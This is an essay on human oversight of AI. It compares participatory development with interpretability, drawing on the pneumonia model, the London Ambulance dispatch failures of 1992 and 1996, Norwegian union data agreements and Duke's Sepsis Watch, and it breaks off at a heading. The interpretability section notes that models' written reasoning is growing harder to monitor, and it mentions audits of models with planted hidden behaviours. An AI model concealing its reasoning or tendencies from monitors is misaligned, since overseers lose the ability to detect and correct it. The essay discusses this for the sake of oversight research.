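# Involving users in AI development as a partial substitute for understanding a system's internals

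## Two ways to oversee an AI system

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch the system and can change what it does or undo its effects. Lawmakers increasingly demand it where AI informs decisions about health, schooling, work or welfare, in the hope that people will catch the software's mistakes. One way to catch them is to study how the system computes its outputs. Another is to know the work the system is used for well enough to spot a bad output, and to have the power to stop it. The people who do that work every day are the obvious candidates for the second kind of oversight, and developers can prepare them for it by involving them from the start of a project. Hardly anyone who works with an AI system is in a position to study its internals, so it matters a good deal how far such involvement can make up for not understanding them.

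A well-known case from medicine illustrates both routes. Rich Caruana and colleagues compared several ways of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die. The most accurate, a neural network, ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than patients in general. Asthmatic patients in the hospital records did die less often, but this was because hospitals typically sent them straight to intensive care, which the records did not show. A hospital that used the scores to decide who could go home would have sent home some of the patients who most needed a bed. Caruana's group preferred a less accurate but transparent model, in which they could see the weight on asthma and change it. A lung physician with no access to the model could have found the same fault by seeing an asthmatic patient's low score and recognizing that it was wrong. But that physician would have had to see the score,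 be paying attention, and have the authority to overrule it.

### The terms

The physician is a domain user, someone who does the work the system supports. Nurses, dispatchers and case workers are other examples. The patient is an affected person, someone the system makes decisions about or can harm, and who may never use it.

Mechanistic transparency is knowledge of the internal computation that produces a system's outputs. An explanation is weaker: it is a stated reason for an output, given by the model or an added tool, and it may not match the real computation. Some tools, for example, highlight the parts of a scan that most influenced a diagnosis. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) point out that such tools only approximate the model, so a physician can doubt the tool as well as the model. They also note that a highlighted patch of tissue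 gives a physician who disagrees with the diagnosis little reason to accept it.

Black-box evidence is what people can learn from a system's inputs and outputs alone, including any reasoning that a language model writes out. White-box evidence comes from a model's weights (the numbers set during training) and its internal activations (the values it computes while handling an input). Domain users almost always have only black-box evidence.

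Participatory development means involving domain users in choosing the problem, data, target, thresholds, tests and changes after launch, and giving them some power over the result. Consultation means asking people for their views without giving them power over the decision. Writers on participatory design usually rank forms of involvement by how much power users get. In the pneumonia case, a developer who consults would interview physicians and then decide alone. Under inclusion, physicians would join the design sessions but choose among options the developer had set. Under collaboration, they would share the decisions and could, for instance, reject "death under usual care" as the prediction target. The clinicians who helped develop Sepsis Watch, a warning system at Duke University Hospital, worked in roughly this way. Under ownership, which gives users the most power, the hospital staff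 commission the system and can also shelve it.

Much of what is called co-design is nearer the weak end of user involvement. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science checked the marks an AI system had given to student tests, then made paper mock-ups of the interface they would want. The participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or under 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. Among other things, they wanted a clearer idea of their own duties and some insight into the AI's strengths and weaknesses. These findings are useful for designing the interface, but the workshops did not cover whether the university should have an automatic grader or what marking scheme it should follow.

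### Three tests for a failure

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and derives four conditions for effective oversight from that purpose. The first is causal power, meaning that the overseer can really change the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work, or an objection that the organisation ignores by default, is only a "pseudo-option". The second is epistemic access, which is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of the situation, including which action would avert the harm. The third is self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it through, which a person may lose after watching a dull screen for hours. The fourth is fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer must actually want to reduce the risk. The paper treats effectiveness as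 a matter of degree.

To judge particular failures, it helps to recast these conditions as three tests. Oversight capacity is the ability of the people around a system to see a failure, recognise it as one, and correct or stop the system in time, so the failure must be visible, recognised and stoppable. Causal power corresponds to the stoppable test. Epistemic access covers the other two, which are separate because expertise doesn't help with a failure that leaves no sign. Self-control and intentions affect both recognition and stopping. A tired overseer may miss the sign, and another may see it but let it pass because overriding the system means filing a report. Sterz and colleagues note that people who expect to have no good explanation for an override may not make one.

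A failure has to pass all three tests, so the proportions multiply. The following figures are illustrative and come from no study. Suppose that 90% of a system's failures leave a sign that users could see, that users recognise 60% of those, and that they can stop 80% of the ones they recognise. Then

0.90 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.432,

and users catch about 43% of all failures. Of every 100 failures, 90 leave a sign, users recognise 54, and they stop about 43. No single figure in the chain looks alarming, yet more than half of the failures get through. Note that each percentage applies only to the failures that passed the test before it, so the calculation does not assume that the tests are independent.

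In the same calculation, if training or involving users raises recognition from 60% to 80%, the share of failures caught rises to about 58%. But if only 20% of failures leave a sign, users with the original skill and power would catch about 10%. Even flawless users with unlimited power would catch only 20%, because no knowledge of the work reveals a failure that leaves no sign.

Involving domain users can affect different tests at different stages of development:

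| Stage | What domain users can add | Test it could improve |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Whether anyone could act on the output in time | Stoppable |
| Choosing the data | How the records came about, and where they mislead | Recognised |
| Choosing the target | A prediction that users can compare with what they know | Recognised |
| Setting thresholds | How many alerts a shift can handle with care | Recognised, stoppable |
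| Testing before launch | Hard local cases and groups that a general test would miss | Visible |
| Changes after launch | Reports of faults, follow-up of outcomes, power to withdraw the system | Visible, stoppable |

Visibility is the hardest of the three for users to improve, but they can still improve it. If a model misses slightly more patients in one group than in another, the difference may not show in any single case, but it would show in a tally of outcomes. Local validation is therefore valuable. It measures a model's performance on data and cases from the place where people will use it. Involving users early can also prevent failures, a benefit that the three tests do not measure.

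They also do not count the errors that overseers introduce by overriding a system that was right. The tests may influence one another, too. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment about people overseeing a drone that crashed. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This finding is about how knowledgeable people felt, not how much they knew, but it gives some reason to suspect that taking away an overseer's power weakens recognition as well.

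### Does anyone need to understand the internals?

One might object that the contest between the two routes rests on a mistake, because nobody needs to understand a system's internals if it demonstrably works. The best-known statement of this view is by the philosopher Alex John London, who applied it to medicine in 2019. Physicians prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and after half a century of using lithium they are still uncertain why it steadies mood. Many rely every day on laboratory tests they could not explain. Their own judgement is often opaque too, since people readily invent reasons for a decision after making it.

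The stronger part of the argument is that explanations can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of cancer implied that removing more tissue would prevent recurrence, and it took clinical trials to show that the theory was false. Researchers expected high doses of beta-carotene and retinyl palmitate to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped the trial early because those who took the supplements had more cancer and more deaths. Where causal knowledge is this patchy, careful measurement protects patients better than a plausible explanation. If the more accurate model is also the opaque one, choosing the simpler model means missed diagnoses. London, quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, holds that unless some other benefit to patients offsets that risk, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice." The claim covers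 fields that lack causal knowledge and would not apply to bridge-building, for example.

On this view, the pneumonia network correctly predicted who would die given the usual care, and the mistake would lie in using it to decide who needs care. The remedy is to validate a model for one specific decision and forbid its use for any other. This is persuasive, but somebody must still notice that the model predicts something different from what the hospital needs to know. In this case, noticing the difference depended on knowing how hospitals treat asthma. A policy of relying on validation therefore needs domain users, or people with their knowledge, to take part when developers choose the prediction target and the tests.

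A further weakness of the comparison with drugs and laboratory tests is that an AI model may lack the safeguards that make a physician's ignorance tolerable in those cases. A physician who does not know how a blood test works relies on specialists who do, on laboratories that calibrate their instruments, and on regulators who can withdraw a product. Drugs whose mechanism nobody knows have still gone through trials, and doctors report their side effects for decades. Moreover, a lithium tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, whereas a model's inputs depend on how each hospital keeps its records. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, answers the lithium comparison with an argument from the ethics of physician care, arguing that physicians must be able to explain a diagnosis or recommendation to patients in order to treat them effectively and respect their autonomy.

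The reply to London most relevant to oversight is that, even if outcomes are what count, as London holds, an accurate AI system may not lead people to accurate decisions. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) collects experiments that show this. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to identify deceptive hotel reviews, with or without the output of a system that was right 86% of the time. Participants were right 55.5% of the time without the system and 53.9% with it, because when they disagreed with it they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. Dell'Acqua found the opposite problem among 181 professional recruiters. Those with an 85% accurate assistant made worse choices than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort when the assistant was better.

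Buijsman adds that mistakes are harder to correct when the reasons behind them are unknown. A person whose application was refused may accept every fact in the file but want to dispute the reasoning, which is impossible if nobody can state it. An organisation that wants to prevent a repeat has to find out why the error occurred. Sometimes the outputs are enough to suggest the cause, as when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. The causes of subtler errors are harder to infer from outputs alone.

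The evidence that explanations help is weaker than the argument needs. Buijsman concedes that the common explanation tools improve people's decisions little or not at all. He also notes that people who see these explanations become no better at predicting what the system will do, and infers that the tools have so far failed to explain anything. That is a fair reading, and a few studies did find less over-reliance when explanations were designed to make checking easier. But on that reading, the benefit of genuine explanations is still largely a prediction. It is also uncertain whether making a system explainable reduces its accuracy, since studies have found no clear trade-off between the two.

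If an opaque system leads to better results in high-stakes work, even after accounting for the problems with how people rely on it, Buijsman sees no outcome-based objection to using it. He recommends giving the system a role in which people can explain the final decision without referring to it. At one health insurer, software pays out the claims it scores highly and passes the others to employees, who assess them without seeing any AI advice. An employee can therefore give reasons for every refusal. The arrangement protects claimants better than it protects the insurer, which finds wrongly paid claims only through regular checks. Because this is a decision about how to organize work, claims staff could help make it without knowing anything about neural networks.

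### Interpretability research in late 2026

The first route depends on an understanding that would have to come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do. Two leading laboratories have scaled back their pursuit of that understanding. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith, Nanda and colleagues (2025) reported that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure practical progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. The Anthropic team now focuses more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour during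 training and use and tracing its causes.

One of Lindsey's reasons matters a great deal for domain users. Researchers can monitor a language model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but Lindsey expects this to become less dependable as models do more of their reasoning internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In terms of the three tests, fewer failures may be visible to anyone with only black-box evidence, however well they know the work.

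White-box tools might restore some of that visibility. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens", a technique that reads out concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers, before they appear in any output. In their evaluations, the new lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier ones did, though they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary. Such a readout gives evidence about particular concepts but falls well short of mechanistic transparency, and somebody still has to recognise what it means and act on it. Researchers can test how much this access adds, for instance through audits of models with a planted hidden behaviour, a tendency that the model does not disclose and that ordinary use may not reveal. For now, the alternative to participation is a partial but improving view of the internals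 rather than full understanding.

### What European law requires of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight without requiring full understanding of the system. Under the rule, published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page (version of 27 July 2026), providers must design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies and unexpected performance, and interpret the output correctly. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and to disregard or reverse an output or halt the system safely. For remote biometric identification,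 two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

None of this amounts to mechanistic transparency. An overseer has to know what the system can and cannot do, which black-box evidence and good local validation could in principle establish. Sterz and colleagues find that the list broadly fits their conditions, with gaps. It omits the system's inputs, and an overseer who does not understand them may misjudge even a clear output. It also barely covers overseers' motivation to do the job well. Article 14 requires the provider to identify the oversight measures but gives domain users no part in choosing them, so a provider could comply without speaking to any nurses.

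These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, postponing them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in its Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards setting out what companies must do to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

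## Computer systems built with and without their users, 1970–1996

European law gives domain users no part in designing the AI systems they may have to oversee. Norway's Working Environment Act of 1977 gave workers such a role for workplace systems in general. Under the Act, employees and their elected representatives "shall take part in designing" the systems that plan and control their work, and employers must train them to understand those systems. The clause grew out of a research project that a trade union had started six years earlier.

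### Norway's unions and the first data agreements

In the late 1960s Norwegian engineering firms were introducing numerically controlled machines, and local branches of the Iron and Metal Workers' Union asked their national office for advice, but it was no surer than they were. In 1970 the union's congress resolved to counteract systems that treat people as "a mechanical and programmable production factor", and to carry out its own studies where management would not cooperate. The idea of a research project came from Kristen Nygaard, research director of the Norwegian Computing Center and co-designer of the programming language Simula, who had been lecturing to trade unionists since 1967. Nygaard and Bergo (1975), in *The Trade Unions*, call it the first major research project in Norway that a union conducted without employers taking part.

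The researchers originally intended to study the planning and control systems then coming into the industry and write reports on them. But Elgsaas and Hegna (2009), in *The Development of Computer Policies in Government, Political Parties, and Trade Unions*, recount that the local representatives could not see what to do with such studies, and that Nygaard feared the reports would sit unread on their shelves. In the autumn of 1971 the steering committee therefore redefined a result as any action by the union, nationally or locally, that used the project's support to gain members more influence over data processing at work.

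The researchers then wrote a textbook on planning, control and data processing for shop stewards, the employees whom union members elect to represent them at a workplace. From the summer of 1972, groups at four companies studied the textbook and investigated questions of their own, with help from outside experts and company staff. They evaluated a new control system at the Kongsberg weapons factory and the plans for a production building at a bicycle factory in Sandnes. Each group then wrote up what it had found and what it wanted. The project ended in the spring of 1973, after about 120 people had helped produce its eight reports.

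The members had learned to question a control system, but nobody was yet obliged to answer them. In 1974, a tyre manufacturer, Viking-Askim, wanted a computer system to control production, and the local union asked Nygaard to help it negotiate. This led to the world's first data agreement, which gave employees a right to information about computer systems and a part in their design, introduction and use. A national framework agreement between the main union confederation and the employers followed in 1975, and a similar one covered the public sector. The 1977 Act then extended the principle to all enterprises and to all planning systems, whether or not they used computers.

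A steward who understands production planning may recognise a bad system, and a data agreement obliges the employer to show the plans early enough for the steward's opinion to matter. The agreements were based on the assumption that stewards would have the chance to gain this knowledge, because workers had long found that the employers' computer experts could not explain themselves or grasp the problems on the shop floor. The rights that Elgsaas and Hegna describe cover information, training and participation, but not a veto.

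Elgsaas and Hegna give the unions' involvement much of the credit for the largely peaceful introduction of computers in Norwegian workplaces. They knew the project firsthand, since both worked at the Computing Center and Elgsaas sat on the project's steering committee. However, their history does not compare these workplaces with ones that lacked an agreement, and a system can be introduced peacefully and still have many faults. The project is better evidence that ordinary employees can learn to assess a technical system than that their assessments made the systems safer.

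### Mock-ups, prototypes and job design

Union projects in Sweden and Denmark followed the Norwegian example, but even a well-informed steward could bargain only over the systems that manufacturers offered. The UTOPIA project (1981–1985) tried to design an alternative. Swedish and Danish researchers worked with the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union on computer tools for newspaper page make-up, a skilled trade that the new equipment threatened.

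Pelle Ehn, one of the researchers, later admitted that their first attempts, in which they interviewed the graphic workers and wrote the usual system descriptions, went badly. They began again by visiting printing plants, trade shows and vendors with the workers, and the two groups spent much longer learning each other's trades. Then they built mock-ups, using a cardboard box as the laser printer and sheets of paper as the screen. A graphic worker would lay out a page as if the equipment were real, while someone changed the paper to show what the computer would display next. When the imagined tool got in the way, the group altered the mock-up and tried again. They built prototypes on a real graphics workstation later, when changes had become more expensive.

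The method works because skilled workers show much of what they know only when they do the work. A typographer may have nothing to say about a data-flow diagram but will notice at once if a tool makes it awkward to crop a picture. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, describe the principle as mutual learning, in which designers learn how people work now and those people learn what the technology could do. They also describe the "tool perspective" that these researchers adopted, which treats a computer as a resource under a skilled worker's control rather than a structure the worker must adapt to.

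In Britain, Enid Mumford of Manchester Business School pursued a related aim with less emphasis on conflict between workers and employers. Her method, ETHICS (Effective Technical and Human Implementation of Computer-based Systems), came from sociotechnical research, which is based on the principle that managers should design a workplace's technology and social organisation together. A design group with members from each grade of user first diagnosed problems with the existing work, partly through a job satisfaction questionnaire. It then set technical and social objectives, drew up options for each, and discarded incompatible pairs. The group ranked the remaining combinations, designed the jobs in detail along with the system, and checked efficiency and satisfaction after the launch. Users made real decisions, but within limits set by senior managers on a steering group.

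Much of this did not last. The newspaper system that came out of UTOPIA never sold widely. In her 2006 history of sociotechnical design, Mumford writes that it lost ground in the 1980s and 1990s as companies turned to cutting costs. Mock-ups and prototypes became common design practice, but often without union backing. In North America, participation more often concerned single features than whole systems or the organisation of work. The original approach also suited a workplace that was acquiring one system and could influence its design. Elmqvist and colleagues note that large corporations and standardised products have since made engagement harder, and they give this as one reason for the field's slow response to complex AI. The role of shop steward in Norway has lasted better than the design methods. Between 2022 and 2025, the Norwegian research institute Fafo (2026) surveyed stewards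 in three unions on topics including how workplace democracy functions during reorganisations.

### The London dispatch system of 1992

The Scandinavian projects left little evidence about system failures, but the London Ambulance Service's computer system failed publicly, and an official inquiry examined the project in detail. Before the computer system, the service handled its 2,000 to 2,500 daily calls on paper. A call taker wrote the details on a form and found the address in a map book. A conveyor belt carried the form towards an allocator for one of three divisions, who chose an ambulance. A dispatcher then telephoned the station or had the crew called by radio. This was supposed to take no more than three minutes in total.

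Management wanted to automate nearly all of the dispatch process at once. The new system would track every vehicle and propose the best one for each call. If the proposed ambulance was within 11 minutes of the incident, the call taker could send it without an allocator looking at the case. The service began working this way on the morning of 26 October 1992 and stopped the next day. According to The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss*, calls disappeared, some incidents got more than one ambulance, and other callers waited several hours. Newspapers alleged that 20 people had died because of the delays, but the inquiry pointed out that no coroner's court had concluded that the delays caused any death.

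The head of another ambulance service, a computer auditor and a former industrial conciliator conducted the inquiry behind South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993). The report shows that users had some part in the project. The control room's services manager helped to write the specification, and the supplier of the terminals in the ambulances changed their design and position after consulting crews. But crews had little part in the specification or the new working method, although the system depended on their pressing the right buttons in the right order. Part of the fault lay with the unions, which were at first reluctant to let their members take part even though management had invited union representatives.

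One form of user influence even made the software worse. Systems Options, the small company that wrote it, was so eager to please that it often made changes for individual users "on the fly", outside the procedure for recording them. These changes altered software that had already passed its tests, without the project group's knowledge, and some introduced new bugs. Making changes for whoever asks is a poor substitute for participatory development, in which users would also have had a say in what to test and when to stop.

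Most of the faults were visible long before the collapse. During nine months of partial operation, screens froze, messages failed to get through, and the software sometimes missed the nearest available ambulance. An error in a formula also made it fail to identify every 53rd vehicle in the fleet. By 26 October, the ambulance service had logged 1,513 problem reports and closed all but 81. It went live with those still open, although by its own grading two would severely degrade the service and another 44 would worsen the care of patients.

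Neither crews nor controllers trusted the system, and many expected it to fail. Don Page, who led the inquiry, blamed management for not listening to staff observations, according to Learning on Screen's catalogue entry for a radio interview, *Don Page on the London Ambulance computer crash* (1993). Managers attributed the trouble to some crews deliberately misusing the equipment, but the inquiry found only circumstantial evidence of this and thought it at most one cause among many. An opposition spokesman quoted in The Independent said a health minister had told MPs five days before the collapse that the problems were "behavioural rather than technical". Users' understanding of the work makes little difference if the people in charge treat their warnings as signs of a bad attitude.

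Until 26 October the controllers could correct the computer's mistakes. They worked with paper copies of each call, tracked vehicles by hand and overrode the computer's suggestions when they were wrong. The full launch used the same software as the week before, but controllers could no longer make these corrections. Management removed the paper, rearranged the room, separated allocators from the radio operators they had worked beside, merged the three divisions into one and told staff to use only the ambulances that the system proposed.

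A vicious circle followed. The computer lost track of some vehicles because of radio black spots, overloaded channels or buttons that crews had not pressed. With fewer ambulances to choose from, it sent the wrong ones, or two to the same address. Each discrepancy generated an exception message for staff to clear, and as these messages built up, the system slowed and unread ones scrolled off the screen. Patients still waiting rang again, which lengthened the telephone queue until the average call rang for about ten minutes. Excluding repeat calls, call volume over the two days was only 6% above the monthly average.

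A second failure, on 4 November, had a different kind of cause. Three weeks earlier a programmer had left in code that used up a little of the server's memory each time an ambulance was sent out. Shortly after two in the morning the memory ran out, the system froze, and the standby server did not take over. The inquiry thought ordinary testing by programmers or users was unlikely to have caught the error. By the time of this failure the controllers had their paper and radios back, so they listened to the recordings to make sure no call had been missed and carried on by hand, with little disruption. The staff coped well with this fault, which they could not have foreseen, because they could now work without the computer. They had suffered badly from the earlier faults, even though they had been complaining about them for months.

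South West Thames Regional Health Authority's inquiry team doubted that more participation would have saved the 1992 system. The team wrote that poor relations with staff gave the project an unsound foundation, but that even the best relations would probably not have rescued software in that state. Consultants had advised allowing 19 months for a ready-made system and longer for a new one, but management demanded a new one in under a year and told bidders that the date was not negotiable. The winning consortium bid about £700,000 less than the next bidder, and the company that wrote the software had never built a comparable system. Nobody tested the complete system under full load. Well-organised staff might have refused to go live, but they would have needed the power to overrule their own board.

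### The replacement of 1996

The service's next system fared much better. In *The turnaround of the London Ambulance Service Computer-Aided Despatch system (LASCAD)*, Fitzgerald and Russo (2005) compare the two projects point by point and find that the second dealt directly with almost everything that had gone wrong in the first. They list user involvement, but also more resources, a relaxed timetable, preparatory projects, thorough testing and a simple system introduced in phases.

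McGrath's *The Golden Circle* gives the most detailed account of what the users did. It draws on interviews and observation between 1998 and 2001, so it relies partly on people's memories of events several years earlier. The developers evaluated four possible solutions and showed a user group prototypes of two. The group and the developers then built one together over nearly nine months. The group deliberately included sceptics, on the theory that colleagues would believe them if they changed their minds. Some trusted staff carried messages between the control room and the technical department, and told their colleagues that they would call a halt if the old mistakes seemed likely to be repeated.

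The launch was due in December 1995, but staff objected to learning an unfamiliar system while calls were increasing towards New Year's Eve, the busiest night of the year. Management postponed it until January, so staff had considerably more say than consultation alone would have given them. One participant remembered being surprised to find that "we really can say what it is that we want".

Their power was still limited. The IT director had already narrowed the project to call taking and drawn what he called a Golden Circle around the 300 people in the control room to keep everyone else out. The staff inside the circle learned of this policy only in 1996. Ambulance crews were outside it and did not know the launch date. McGrath regards the arrangement as unequal but not repressive, and reports that control room staff kept the crews' needs in mind.

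| | 1992 system | 1996 system |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | Call taking, vehicle tracking, choosing and sending ambulances | Call taking |
| Who chose the ambulance | The software, in most cases | People |
| Developer | Outside company, new to dispatch | In-house team |
| Control room staff | A manager on the project team | A user group that tried prototypes and delayed the launch |
| Ambulance crews | Little say | No direct say |
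| Timetable | Fixed by management in advance | Adjusted to what staff could cope with |

It is hard to credit participation with the whole difference, because the 1996 system did only what the most successful part of the 1992 system had done. Computerised call taking had worked tolerably from January 1992, despite frozen screens and one call that got stuck in a printer, and according to McGrath it was the part that "no one really wanted to let go of" after the collapse. The functions that brought the service down were tracking, choosing and sending ambulances, and the second project left these out. By the end of 2001 a computerised map showed where the ambulances were, but staff still chose and sent them largely by hand. The 1996 project could also do without the crews' involvement without much harm, since it required nothing new of them. A system that relied on crews to report their position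 would have been a harder test of user participation.

Response times improved after the launch. In the last quarter of 1996, ambulances reached 36% of emergencies within 8 minutes, up from an average of 16% in 1995, and 91% within 14 minutes, up from 74%. Both figures were still below the national standards of 50% and 95%. The new software does not explain all of the improvement, because the service had also received nearly £15 million in extra funding and its managers had orders to change rosters, redistribute staff among stations and keep crews on standby in their vehicles. *Cartographies of Catastrophe and Competency* (Atkinson and Brooks, 2010) also cites a new chief executive, a project manager with experience of police systems and a pay settlement. Staff had also grown used to change through smaller projects, such as new uniforms and a new telephone system.

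Participation most plausibly explains why the system suited the work and why people with good reason to distrust a computer were willing to use it. According to Atkinson and Brooks, the developers studied the staff's manual procedures and built them into the software. They probably could not have done that well without the staff. The smaller scope and slower pace probably did more to prevent a second disaster, but the two explanations overlap because the users were one reason for the slower pace. One success and one failure that differ in so many ways cannot show how much each factor contributed.

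Despite that experience, the service had to abandon its first attempt to introduce a commercial dispatch system, CommandPoint, in June 2011. It tried again in March 2012, after three live tests, The Register (2012) reported.

### What the reviews of user participation measured

Larger samples might separate the effects of user participation from those of other factors that tend to accompany it, and information systems researchers have been collecting such samples for decades. In 1984, Blake Ives and Margrethe Olson reviewed 22 studies and concluded that much of the research was methodologically weak and had not convincingly shown a benefit from participation.

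Jun He and William King's 2008 meta-analysis, *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development*, combined 82 empirical studies and found participation to be minimally to moderately beneficial. By the usual convention, a correlation of about 0.1 is small and one of about 0.3 is moderate, and a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in an outcome. Participation had a stronger effect on users' attitudes and behaviour, such as their satisfaction and willingness to use the system, than on productivity.

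A systematic review by Muneera Bano and Didar Zowghi, published in 2015, covered 87 studies of user involvement and system success from 1980 to 2012. Of these, 52 reported a positive contribution, 12 reported a negative one, and 23 were inconclusive. A positive result in 60% of studies is respectable, but the review counted results instead of pooling effects, so it gave small surveys the same weight as large ones and did not measure the size of the benefit. The studies also defined success differently, often as user satisfaction.

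Neither review estimates what share of a system's errors users caught, or whether involving them raised that share, which is a serious gap for oversight. Satisfaction is a doubtful substitute, since people who helped build a system may like it more for that reason and check it less. Users who notice more errors may also be less satisfied, like the controllers who rightly distrusted the 1992 system. And since well-run projects are more likely to involve their users, good management may explain some of the correlation, as it may in London.

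### Rules that someone could read

Participation in these projects had the advantage that the systems followed rules people had written and somebody could check. Letting call takers send any ambulance within 11 minutes of an incident was a project decision, so the controllers could know about it without reading the code, and anyone who knew London's traffic or the habits of its crews could argue with it. A steward at Kongsberg could ask what a planning system took into account and expect an engineer to be able to find out.

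Programmers could also inspect the code for faults that users could not diagnose. An allocator might have noticed that a particular ambulance never appeared on the screen, but would probably not have guessed that the same thing happened to every 53rd vehicle without examining the formula. Controllers saw no sign of the memory fault until the system slowed down, but investigators traced it to a particular piece of code and a change made three weeks before. Users and programmers could therefore share oversight, with users reporting that something was wrong and programmers finding out why. In London the programmers' part was weak because the supplier's quality control was part-time and not independent, but a better-run project could have used existing methods to do it well.

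Developers of a trained model cannot rely on this division of labour. The pneumonia network learned from hospital records during training to treat asthma as a good sign. Nobody wrote that rule, so there was no line in the program that a reviewer could have found and deleted.

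## Sepsis Watch at Duke University Hospital

Since November 2018, emergency staff at Duke University Hospital in Durham, North Carolina, have had a deep learning system called Sepsis Watch to help them find patients with sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. Like the pneumonia network, its model learned from hospital records. Instead of trying to explain its outputs, the developers tested it at length on Duke's own patients and involved clinicians at almost every stage. Sepsis Watch is therefore an unusually direct test of involving users without explaining the model to them.

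Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) argue from this experience in *The Human Body is a Black Box* that developers can build trust and accountability without an interpretable model. The title comes from a remark by a researcher on the team, whose point, as Elish (2018) records in *The Stakes of Uncertainty*, was that doctors treat sepsis without understanding its causes. Both accounts come from people close to the project. Sendak, Futoma and their colleagues helped to develop or evaluate the system, and one of those colleagues is Elish, an anthropologist who observed the work.

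### The clinicians' part in the design

Front-line clinicians proposed the project in October 2015 to an innovation team at Duke that selects projects mainly for the importance of the problem, not the novelty of the technology. The hospital had already tried an automatic warning for deteriorating patients, but it did not improve patient outcomes. It produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some high-risk patients, and clinicians cancelled 86% of the notifications. (Elish gives 63.4% for what seems to be the same system, so the two figures may measure different things.)

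Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) report in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that the clinicians thought the hospital mostly failed septic patients after somebody had noticed the sepsis. Treatment follows a "bundle", a set of tests and drugs with deadlines at three and six hours. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which runs the main public health insurance programmes in the United States, scores hospitals on how often they complete the bundle, using a measure called SEP-1. Of 1,377 adults who developed sepsis in Duke's emergency department between March and August 2018, 90% had blood cultures taken within three hours, 77% had a lactate test and 62% received antibiotics, but only 51% got all three. The clinicians therefore asked for software that would track each patient's treatment as well as predict who was at risk.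 Much of Sepsis Watch is in effect a timed checklist, which data scientists working alone might well have left out.

Clinicians also had to define sepsis for the model to predict, because doctors have no agreed definition and experts who review the same records often reach different diagnoses. A group of them chose criteria that matched SEP-1 and that a computer could check, and set the threshold and time window for each. The project started in the emergency department because 68% of sepsis began within 24 hours of a patient's arrival there. Clinicians helped choose which patients to include, specified the data elements and reviewed how the software represented them. The data covered about 42,000 hospital stays, all at Duke, because the clinicians expected a model built on local records to do better than an imported one.

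Hospital staff take measurements at irregular times, which makes the records hard for a neural network to use. The developers therefore used a multitask Gaussian process to estimate a continuous curve for each vital sign and laboratory value, allowing for the uncertainty between readings. Every hour, a recurrent neural network combines values from those curves with fixed facts such as age and earlier illnesses. It uses them to update a running summary of the patient's stay and produce a risk between 0 and 1. The developers left the Gaussian process out of the first live version because it added engineering work and hardly improved performance. The model uses 86 variables, according to Duke Health's *Duke’s Augmented Intelligence System Helps Prevent Sepsis in the ED*.

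The project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, or roughly four years' work for one person, not counting work by students and trainees.

### Why the developers left the score unexplained

The team gave interpretability a low priority, partly because sepsis treatment is much the same whatever the cause, so a physician can start it without knowing the cause. Clinical leaders cared more about positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who really develop sepsis, and were willing to give up interpretability to improve it. Like London, Sendak and colleagues compare such models to laboratory tests, and they note that researchers disagree about what makes a model interpretable. Elish reports that the researchers felt obliged to test an uninterpretable model more rigorously than an interpretable one. Their technical lead thought that no amount of relationship-building could have won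 trust for a model that did worse than competing models on held-out data.

The argument is persuasive about choosing a treatment but weaker about deciding whether to believe the score. An explanation might cover why the patient is developing sepsis or why the model produced a high score, and knowing why the score is high is just as useful when medicine can't explain the sepsis. For example, the physician should check on the patient if the score rose because the patient's blood pressure is falling, but a rise caused by the physician ordering a test for infection only reflects what the physician already suspected.

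### From the silent period to the telephone call

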